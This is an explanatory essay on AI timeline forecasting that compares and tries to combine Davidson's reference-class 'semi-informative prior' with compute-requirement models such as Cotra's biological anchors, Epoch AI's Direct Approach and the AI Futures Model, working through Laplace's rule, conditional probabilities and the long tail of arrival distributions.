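# Combining reference-class priors with compute-requirement models of when advanced AI arrives

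## The problem of joining two kinds of forecast

Researchers who forecast when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive mostly use one of two methods. Some use the record of past research to estimate how often ambitious goals succeed and how long success takes. Others estimate how much computation an advanced system would need, then work out when a developer could afford it. The best-known forecast of each kind dates from 2020 or 2021. The two give similar chances of arrival by 2030 but very different chances by 2100. Anyone who finds merit in both methods needs to combine the forecasts, which can be done in more than one way.

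### AGI, TAI and the unit of computation

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. A program that matched a good accountant at a thousand times the salary would not count. A single program could meet the definition, and so could a collection of narrower systems that together can do all these tasks.

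Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI, whether general or narrow, with an impact on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's who wrote the best-known compute forecast, quantified this in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% a year after it, so she counts AI as transformative if it could speed up economic growth tenfold. A world economy growing at 2 or 3% a year would then grow at 20 or 30%, enough to double its output within four years. In another interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that the term refers to whatever could make AI extremely good or extremely bad for the world, and that it lets people discuss this without first settling whether one program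 or many systems will bring it about, or whether the software has feelings.

Forecasters count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a training run measures how much work the computers did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's forecast, puts the training of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a different quantity: the speed of a machine or a brain.)

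Both kinds of forecast produce an arrival distribution, which gives the probability that AGI or TAI arrives in each period. Some of the probability may fall after 2100 or on its never arriving. That portion is called the long tail, and most of the disagreement is about it.

### The outside view and the inside view

Someone who wants to know when a new bridge will open can look up how late comparable bridges ran, or go through the contractor's schedule stage by stage. The first is an outside view, a forecast from the base rates of similar past cases (the reference class) that leaves aside how this particular bridge gets built. The second is an inside view, a forecast from an explicit account of how the event will come about. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Davidson takes the phrase "outside view" from Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and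 Slow*.

Davidson applies the outside view by imagining a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since received only a short bulletin each year. Each bulletin gives the number of AI researchers, the amount of computation that goes into AI systems, and the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The answer may draw on how other ambitious technologies fared, but not on what AI systems can do, what AI researchers predict, how AI systems compare with the brain, or how much computation AGI might take. Davidson admits that this stretches the usual meaning of "outside view", since the number of researchers is not itself a past case. He thinks the stretch is small because such facts matter mainly through the comparisons they suggest with earlier technologies.

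He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering further evidence. This one is "semi-informative" because it draws on common sense and reference classes, whereas a textbook prior might assume complete ignorance.

Cotra's biological anchors forecast takes the inside view, using a compute-requirement model. The model estimates the computation needed to train a transformative system, with the human brain and its evolution as guides, and compares that with a projection of how much computation developers will be able to afford.

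### Conditional probabilities and Bayes' rule

Two different numbers can both pass for "the probability of arrival between 2050 and 2100". Suppose a forecaster puts 50% on arrival before 2050, 25% on the half-century after that, and 25% on later or never. Seen from today, the chance of arrival between 2050 and 2100 is 25%. Now suppose 2050 comes and nothing has happened. Half of the original probability has gone, the 25% is half of what remains, and so the chance of arrival in the next fifty years is 50%. The 25% is the unconditional probability of arrival in that period. The 50% is conditional on no arrival before it:

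P(arrival in the period, given none before) = P(arrival in the period) ÷ P(no arrival before the period)

Published forecasts do not always make clear whether a probability is conditional. Davidson writes his central estimate, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, as a plain probability, but it is conditional on no AGI by the end of 2020. If he adds the condition that AGI has not arrived by 2025 either, the figure drops to 4.6%, with five of the sixteen years already past.

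Bayes' rule covers the more general case, where evidence bears on a choice between hypotheses. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 1 on a hypothesis mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 1 to 4 mean 20%. The likelihood of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis is how probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true. For two rival hypotheses, A and B:

odds on A after the evidence = odds on A before the evidence × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

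In an example from Davidson, God has tossed a coin out of sight. Each press of a red button has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails. At first the odds on heads are 1 to 1, so the chance of a pop is 40.5%, the average of 80% and 1%. Someone then presses the button and hears nothing. The chance of silence was 20% under heads and 99% under tails, so the odds on heads become 1 × 20/99, or roughly 1 to 5. The probability of heads is now about 17%, and the chance that a second press makes a pop falls to about 14%.

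Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters here. If silence had been equally likely under heads and tails, it would not have changed the odds, however surprising it was.

### How far apart the forecasts were in 2023

In January 2023 the research group Epoch AI published a review comparing Cotra's, Davidson's and several other forecasts. Its staff found biological anchors the most compelling inside-view model and rated the semi-informative prior best among the outside-view models. Some forecasts lacked figures for some of the years compared, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using curves fitted to the figures it had. The last column below shows the probability that remains after 2100.

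| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% |
| Semi-informative prior (Davidson) | 6% | 11% | 20% | 80% |

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts differ by 2 percentage points for 2030, 36 for 2050 and 58 for 2100. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2052 in Cotra's forecast and after 2100 in Davidson's.

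The two forecasts nearly agree on the chance of arrival by 2030 but differ widely on the two decades after it. If advanced AI has not arrived by 2030, the formula above gives a 42% chance of arrival in the following twenty years on Cotra's figures (39 points out of the remaining 92) and about 5% on Davidson's (5 out of 94). The choice of forecast therefore makes little difference to someone concerned only with the 2020s, but it matters to anyone planning for the 2040s.

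Epoch AI attributes most of the gap between the two kinds of forecast to the long tail of the outside view. Outside-view models give a lot of probability to dates centuries away, which Epoch AI interprets as futures where AGI requires several unforeseen breakthroughs. Inside-view models extrapolate trends in inputs that people already understand, such as cheaper computation, and those trends reach most estimates of the computation AGI requires within the century. On this reading, the two forecasters may agree on every trend but differ over how much probability to give to obstacles that the trends don't reveal.

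These figures are now out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the central estimates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. The two 2023 forecasts are still useful because they show the problem clearly: there is one of each kind, both are fully worked out, and the gap between them is large.

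### Two proposals for joining them

Epoch AI treats the forecasts as rival models and takes a linear average, multiplying each model's probability of arrival by a weight and adding the results. The weight is the probability the forecaster assigns to that model's assumptions being right.

Davidson offers his distribution as a starting point for readers to revise using evidence he deliberately left out. Cotra's report is one such piece of evidence, and a reader who finds it convincing should move Davidson's probabilities towards hers.

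Epoch AI warns that a combined forecast is sensitive to the subjective weights and even more sensitive to the method of combination.

### Forecasts of different events

Strictly, the two forecasts concern different things, though both proposals assume they concern the same one. Davidson's probabilities are for the existence of AGI. According to Epoch AI, Cotra asks when an AI project might be able to obtain the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single model that would match the impact of the industrial revolution if many copies of it ran at once. She uses the date when this computation becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI arrives. The actual arrival could be later if a developer with enough computation meets another obstacle, such as regulation, or earlier if researchers find a different, cheaper route. For these reasons, Cotra thinks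 her model gives too high a probability for early dates and too low a probability for late ones.

Even setting affordability aside, AGI and TAI could arrive in either order. TAI would come first if a set of narrow systems sped up growth tenfold while still failing at many things people can do. Or AGI might exist in one company's laboratory well before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when people deploy it widely, and when society measurably changes. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades, although software can spread much faster than electric motors did.

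The choice of milestone can change a survey forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116, 69 years later, though many people would describe the two events in the same words.

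The mismatch between milestones probably explains little of the gap between Cotra and Davidson. Davidson chose 2036 as his headline year partly so that readers could compare his figure with an earlier estimate for TAI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, so he evidently thought the two milestones close enough to compare. He also concedes that his inputs rest on subjective judgements, which may not respond to small changes in the milestone. Epoch AI similarly guesses that Cotra would likely have used the same biological anchors under a somewhat different definition of TAI. If both are right, rewording the definitions would not move either forecast very far, and certainly not by 58 points.

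That insensitivity is also a weakness, because a method that gives nearly the same number for two different events cannot distinguish between them, and combining it with another method does not change that. Epoch AI therefore advises taking combined timelines with "an extra pinch of salt". A combined figure for 2050 is the probability of something roughly like AGI or TAI, so two people who accept the figure could still disagree in 2050 about whether the event had happened.

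## Forecasting AI arrival from reference classes

Davidson's isolated observer knows how long people have been trying to build AGI and that nobody has managed it. Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to turn such a record into a probability. Davidson starts from this rule, finds that it gives absurd answers about the first years of AI research, and corrects it with a starting probability based on the history of other research.

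### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any observations. Bayes' rule then gives (N + 1)/(N + 2) as the probability of a sunrise tomorrow. The answer is the same as if the observer had seen two extra days before the count began, one with a sunrise and one without. These two imaginary days are called virtual observations.

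For AGI, take each calendar year of research as a trial and start counting in 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and 64 failures. With the two virtual observations added, that makes one success in 66, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails as well, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability of sixteen more failures, up to the end of 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

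which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives implausibly high probabilities when applied from 1956. Before any real trial there are only the two virtual observations, so the chance of success is 50% in the first year, 91% over the first ten years, and more than 98% over the first 64. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds in its first year, and people knew that in 1956. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it didn't arrive in earlier years. Davidson thinks there was good reason for doubt before anyone had tried, and that ignoring it makes the 20% too high.

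The 50% also applies to whatever unit of time the forecaster chooses as a trial, and nothing about the problem favours one unit over another. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Davidson's forum post announcing the work. He pointed out that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field were "gloriously optimistic". Whether a trial is a year or a day also stops mattering once enough time has passed. If AGI does not arrive before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10% chance by 2036 either way. He suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, because we know AGI is "highly ambitious" only from having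 failed to build it for 65 years.

Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. Even in the best examples of quick and dramatic progress he could find, milestones took more than fifty years on average, and his list left out the many projects that failed. He conceded that hindsight might have influenced his choice of starting probability, which would make his forecasts too low. Davidson's case is stronger on the main point, because a rule that gave such a high probability of AGI by 2020 did badly on its only test.

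### The general rule

Davidson keeps the repeated trials and lets the forecaster choose the starting point. Suppose the virtual observations consist of α successes and β failures. The first-trial probability is then α/(α + β), the share of them that are successes. After n real failures the chance on the next trial is α/(α + β + n). Dividing top and bottom by α, and writing γ for (α + β)/α, gives

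chance on the next trial = 1/(γ + n/α)

The first-trial probability is 1/γ, so a large γ means AGI looked hard before anyone tried. The number of virtual successes, α, controls how quickly each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule sets γ = 2 and α = 1.

Davidson chooses α, the number of virtual successes, by asking how far a given run of failures should lower someone's probability estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and α is 0.1, fifty years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600. He considers this far too large a drop, because fifty failures are unsurprising when the chance of success is 1/100. If α is 10, even a hundred failures lower the estimate only to 1/110, which seems too little. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1, which gives 1/150 after fifty failures and 1/200 after a hundred. Setting α to 1 also makes γ easy to interpret, since the chance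 of success within the first γ − 1 trials is then exactly 50%.

His central calendar-year case has γ = 300 and α = 1. The chance for 2021, after 64 failures, is 1/364. As with Laplace's rule, most of the terms cancel when the yearly chances of failure are multiplied together:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and ten years will remain until 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, and the chance by 2100 becomes 1 − 369/443, or about 17%. The 2036 figure falls from 4.2% almost entirely because six fewer years remain; the yearly chance only moves from 1/364 to 1/370.

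The same arithmetic for other first-trial probabilities, with one virtual success throughout, gives:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, if none by end of 2020 | By 2036, if none by end of 2026 | By 2100, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The starting date matters much less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work, would add thousands of failures if every year counted equally. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by its technological progress or economic growth. The period before 1956 then counts for only 139 to 220 trials, and the central estimate falls to about 3%.

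### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Almost everything therefore depends on γ, and this is where the reference classes come in. Davidson uses four.

Davidson considers the most informative reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, they suggest a 50% chance of success within fifty years of effort, or a first-trial probability of about 1/50. But the list leaves out failures, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it. He conservatively estimates a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. He would not go below 1/3000, which would mean about a 3% chance after a hundred years of sustained work by a well-funded field.

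Past technologies that transformed work and society give an upper limit on the annual chance of AGI. If history contains two such developments, and their likelihood in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the chance of another is about 1/130 a year. The chance of AGI should be lower, because AGI is only one of the forms that development could take. This reference class is weak because it may contain no past development as large as AGI would be.

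Another limit comes from applying the method to everything else that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If it implied that several world-changing technologies would arrive each decade, it would be wrong. Davidson supposes that scientists were working on about ten such technologies and gets a ceiling of 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers.

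The reference class with the best data is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. But Davidson treats this class as the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He uses no formula, calls all the arguments "fairly weak", and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who took the ancient ambitions seriously would get a much lower number. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the choice of reference classes greatly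 affects the result. The method makes that choice and its consequences explicit, but doesn't make the choice less subjective.

### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort. A handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands did by 2020, but the calendar-year version gives both years the same weight. As an alternative, Davidson counts a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI rises by 1%.

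The percentage comes from a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R the total researcher-years so far. The model sets the rate of progress at

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. As long as φ is below 1, which Davidson thinks the history of twentieth-century research supports, adding up progress over time makes A proportional to R raised to a fixed power. Each 1% rise in R then produces the same percentage rise in A. If every 1% rise in A is equally likely to be the one that yields AGI, so is every 1% rise in R.

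Counting each researcher-year as a separate trial would be simpler, but it gives odd results when the workforce is growing. It concentrates the probability of AI's arrival in a narrow span of years. And after a thousand years of growing but unsuccessful effort, the forecaster would consider success in the following year as likely as before.

The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson chooses it so that the two versions agree for a field that grows at an ordinary pace. He takes that pace to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown faster, at about 11% a year judging by published papers. At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure to 2020 count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more, so the chance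 of success by 2036 is about 1 − 458/497, or 8%.

Faster growth in AI research makes past failures count for more, but it also adds more future attempts, and with a first-trial probability this low, the extra attempts have the larger effect. The chance of advanced AI by 2036 would be 3.2% if AI research grew at 3% a year and 11% if it grew at 21%. If 8.6% is the ordinary growth rate for a research field, the central estimate drops from 8% to 5.1%.

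### The overall forecast

Davidson's overall forecast puts an initial weight of 30% each on calendar-year trials, researcher-year trials and trials based on computation, and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. This mixture gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Davidson's low estimate is 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. It uses a starting probability of 1/1000, ignores computation and assigns a 20% probability to advanced AI being impossible. His high estimate is 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100. It uses a starting probability of 1/100, assumes rapid growth in research inputs and gives most of its weight to a late starting date, which excludes much of the record of failure. Davidson regards both estimates as quite extreme because each combines several inputs that push it in the same direction.

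The overall forecast is nearly double the plain calendar-year case by 2036 (8% against 4.2%) but only slightly higher by 2100 (20% against 18%). Davidson assumes that growth in the number of researchers slows to about 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on computation levels off, so the surge in trials is temporary. The allowance for impossibility also lowers the overall forecast for 2100. Counting inputs moves some of the probability earlier, but most of it remains beyond 2100.

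### The power-law tail

With one virtual success, the probability of AGI arriving in exactly the nth year of effort, as seen from 1956, is approximately

β/(β + n)²

where β = γ − 1, or 299 in the central case. For the first century or two this falls slowly. Once n is much larger than β it falls in proportion to 1/n², and a decline of this kind, in proportion to a fixed power of n, is called a power law. With α virtual successes the power is 1 + α.

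Power laws fall much more slowly than the exponential decline that comes from a known, constant chance. The table compares the two, with a first-year chance of 1/300 in every column.

| Years of effort | Still no AGI, 1 virtual success | Still no AGI, 0.5 virtual successes | Still no AGI, chance fixed at 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 58% | 37% |
| 600 | 33% | 45% | 13% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 2% |
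| 2,500 | 11% | 24% | 0.02% |

The difference comes from learning from past failures. Nobody knows the true annual chance of developing AGI, so a long run of failures is evidence that the chance is low. If the chance were known to be 1/300 every year, past failures would not change the forecast for the next year. Davidson argues that after 10,000 years without AGI, it would be unreasonable to still give the next year a 1/300 chance. The longer AGI has failed to arrive, the longer he would expect the wait to continue.

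In the central calendar-year case, with no AGI by the end of 2026, this gives an 83% chance that AGI has still not arrived by 2100, about 44% by 2500 and 27% by 3000. The researcher-year version has an even longer tail because the number of researchers can't grow forever. Once it levels off, each further 1% increase in total effort, which counts as one trial, takes longer than the last. In Davidson's example, the workforce grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, which leaves a 41% chance that AGI has still not arrived after 1.2 million years of effort.

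The reference classes mainly constrain the chance of success in the first century or so, so figures like that should not be read as findings about the distant future. The shape beyond that follows from the number of virtual successes, which Davidson chose by judging how much failure should change his estimate. He did not base that number on any view about the tail, and he says he has no strong intuitions about probabilities so remote.

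The same mathematics makes the method unsuitable for forecasters who expect success by a particular point, because it cannot spread probability evenly up to that point. For example, if a forecaster is 90% sure that success will come within twenty trials and uses one virtual success, the method has to put more than half of the probability on the first three trials. Davidson recommends a different distribution for people who have an end point in mind.

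### What decades of failure can and cannot show

Decades of failed attempts to build AGI do not by themselves show that it is very unlikely to arrive soon, although sceptics often argue that they do. In Davidson's formula, if the yearly chance starts at 1/1000, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/1064, and the forecast for the sixteen years after 2020 falls from 1.6% to 1.5%. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 on these grounds therefore needs to justify having believed in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries.

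Past failure to develop advanced AI lowers high starting probabilities more than low ones. Laplace's starting probability of 50% falls to 1/66 a year, which still gives a 20% chance by 2036. Even with the adjusted count of trials back to 5000 BC, the chance by 2036 is between 5% and 7%. A forecast well below that needs a basis other than the time that has passed without success.

A forecaster may doubt that AGI can be built at all. If they start with 20% on impossibility and 80% on the 1/300 rule, their probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%. The weight on impossibility rises only to 23% by 2020, because the 1/300 rule never made early success likely. If they put the 80% on Laplace's rule instead, the weight on impossibility rises above 90%, and their probability of AGI by 2036 is less than 2%. The failures therefore produce a very low forecast only for someone who was extremely confident of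 early success.

Another argument is that several independent problems remain unsolved. If three problems each have a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the chance that all three are solved by then is 0.8%. This could be a good argument, but it requires evidence about what AI still lacks, and Davidson's observer doesn't have that kind of evidence.

### Insights and economic phase transitions

Epoch AI's 2023 review covers two other outside-view models, which reach similar conclusions by different routes.

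The insights-based model treats AI as a collection of discoveries. It fits a straight line to the cumulative number of discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s that handles sequences such as text. The user supplies a probability distribution for the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers already have, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will have the rest. This gives a 4% probability of advanced AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median arrival date later than the year 3000. The model's weak point is its assumption that discoveries accumulate at a constant rate. They could slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more people join the search.

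The phase-transition model builds on economist Robin Hanson's work on the rare occasions when the world moved to a much faster mode of economic growth. It uses his counts of how many times the economy doubled in size between these transitions to estimate how many more doublings will pass before the next one. The forecaster must then judge whether AI will be the cause, so the model is not purely an outside view. Its probabilities are 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

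The three outside-view models give 15%, 20% and 21% for 2100. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because models that share an assumption about how slowly probability fades tend to place much of it far in the future. The insights-based model includes a Pareto distribution, the standard form of power law, as an option. A Pareto is also a candidate for the waiting times in the phase-transition work, and Davidson's distribution behaves like one in its tail.

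### Does a first-trial probability mean anything?

Some critics reject the repeated-trials model entirely. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people worked on it, because the materials and the theory did not exist. The chance of success was zero for a very long time and then rose quickly as people developed the prerequisites. On this view, there was no meaningful chance of building AGI in 1956, so the first-trial probability describes nothing and a forecast derived from it is worthless. Repeated trials might describe only the short final stage of the light bulb's history, when Thomas Edison's workshop tested one filament after another.

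Davidson accepts that treating research as a series of trials is unrealistic, but replies that his results don't depend on it. A forecaster can instead state a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require. The formulas stay the same, and the first-trial probability becomes a number that sets the height of the distribution's curve. He argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how much the failures since then should change that view, and how fast research inputs will grow. Any other reasonable distribution that kept those judgements fixed should give a probability of AGI by 2036 within a factor of two of his.

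He tested this with models closer to the critics' account. In one of them, AGI requires several independent achievements, so success in the early years is close to impossible. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, as in his central case. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades, including the years just before 2036. When the achievements had to come one after another, the yearly chance started lower and stayed low for longer, but after about fifty years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

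These tests answer the complaint about the shape of the curve reasonably well, although Davidson tried only a few such models and says the argument is not watertight. They give less support to the 25% chance of AGI within a century, which he held fixed. That figure comes from the reference classes, and a critic who thinks the prerequisites for AGI are centuries away will reject it. The models also agree partly because none of them contains any information about how many steps remain, so they all allow the next step to be the last.

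## Forecasting AI arrival from computing requirements

Davidson's isolated observer has no idea how much work remains before AGI. A compute-requirement model starts from an estimate of it.

### Setting requirements against budgets

These models combine a probability distribution over the computation needed to train an advanced AI system with a projection of the computation a developer can afford each year. The projection multiplies the money spent on the largest training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and a multiplier for better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms then become ten times as efficient, a run of the same size achieves what would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2023 algorithms. Forecasters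 call this adjusted figure "effective FLOP" or "effective compute".

The forecaster then finds the year in which affordable FLOP first reaches each possible requirement, and assigns the requirement's probability to that year. Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2026, and this amount grows tenfold every two years. The forecaster thinks TAI needs one of three amounts. The last column shows the results if growth slows to tenfold every ten years after 2036.

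| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Probability | Date with steady growth | Date if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 30% | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10³¹ | 50% | 2036 | 2036 |
| 10³⁶ | 20% | 2046 | 2086 |

With steady growth, the chance of arrival is 30% by 2030, 80% by 2036 and 100% by 2046. A tenfold error in a requirement moves its date by only two years, and a requirement would have to exceed 10⁶³ FLOP to push arrival past 2100. So such a model has a long tail only if the forecaster assumes that growth slows or stops, or assigns some probability to none of the listed amounts being enough.

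### Biological anchors

The first forecasts based on computing requirements used the human brain as the benchmark. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed in 1988 and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

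Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Epoch AI lists the six estimates she drew from biology, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training PaLM took more than twice as much, and PaLM did not transform the economy. The evolution anchor is far larger, because it counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a system with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

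The other three anchors assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power and use observed scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. They differ in "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. Training takes more computation when the horizon is longer. Feedback is immediate for a program that predicts the next word of a text, but might take months for one that learns to run a business.

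Cotra gave these three anchors 65% of the weight, including 30% for the medium horizon. The lifetime, evolution and genome anchors share 25%. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low, and it accounts for nearly half of the 22% probability her forecast gives to advanced AI arriving after 2100 or never. The six anchors contribute little to that 22% relative to their combined weight, because even the largest computing requirement may be met by 2100. Holden Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that, on Cotra's projections, training runs at the high end of her range will probably become affordable this century.

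### Changes in 2023

Cotra projected spending, hardware and algorithms as trends that AI itself does not affect. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which is separate from his semi-informative prior, kept her way of estimating the requirement but let AI speed up its own development. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and uses a parameter for how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises, software improves, effective compute grows, and AI can take over still more tasks. Each further improvement in software takes more effort than the one before, which slows this loop.

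Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for AGI. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated data the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI later built a related model, *GATE* (2025), that also covers the wider economy. In GATE, automation raises output, which affects investment in further AI development. The model's median settings give 2034.

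This kind of feedback further lowers the probability that advanced AI arrives very late, because partial automation speeds up the remaining automation. Epoch AI notes that models without this feedback can overestimate the chance of especially long waits.

In Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimated computing requirements from a scaling law instead of from the brain. The scaling law is an equation that predicts a language model's errors from its size and the amount of text it learns from. As the errors shrink, a judge has to read more of the model's writing to tell it from a person's. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because AI that could write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens (words or parts of words). Epoch AI's staff guessed that a human judge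 needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect one, so a model that passes for a scientist over a whole paper would have to fool a perfect judge for only about a hundred tokens. The scaling law then gives the computation required to reach that level.

The result is an upper limit, because someone may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Epoch AI therefore shifted the distribution towards lower values. It also adjusted it because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.

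The Direct Approach gives a 57% chance of TAI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its median is 2029, but its 90th percentile is 2084. This long tail comes from the limits on growth. Spending levels off as it nears a set share of the world economy, and gains from better algorithms and specialised chips also run out, so if developers don't meet the compute requirement during the fast growth, they may not meet it for decades. Until January 2024, the published charts left out the 9% remaining after 2100 because Epoch AI rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% within this century.

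### How the AI Futures Model uses time horizons

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, released its current model in December 2025. The model's main milestones are:

- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI can do all of a company's AI research, and human researchers no longer add anything.
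- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This is the closest of the three to AGI, though the bar is higher.

The model estimates the requirement from measurements of what AI can already do, rather than from the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and finds the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, called the AI's time horizon. The forecaster estimates how the horizon grows with effective compute, guesses how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and calculates the effective compute needed to reach it. The model then projects effective compute forward, including the boost from automated research, to find the date. The model repeats this calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of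 dates is the forecast.

The main difficulty is guessing the necessary horizon. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess was three years of human work at an 80% success rate, while his co-author Eli Lifland's was about 125 years. They also assume that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require an infinite horizon. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's post disputed this, arguing that a finite machine always has a finite horizon and that a programmer's whole career contains only about ten years of actual programming. If the trend is a plain exponential and Kokotajlo's other settings are unchanged, his date for an automated coder is five years later, in 2034.

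The measurements have also become less precise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks left to separate the best models.

### Evidence from coding speed and revenue

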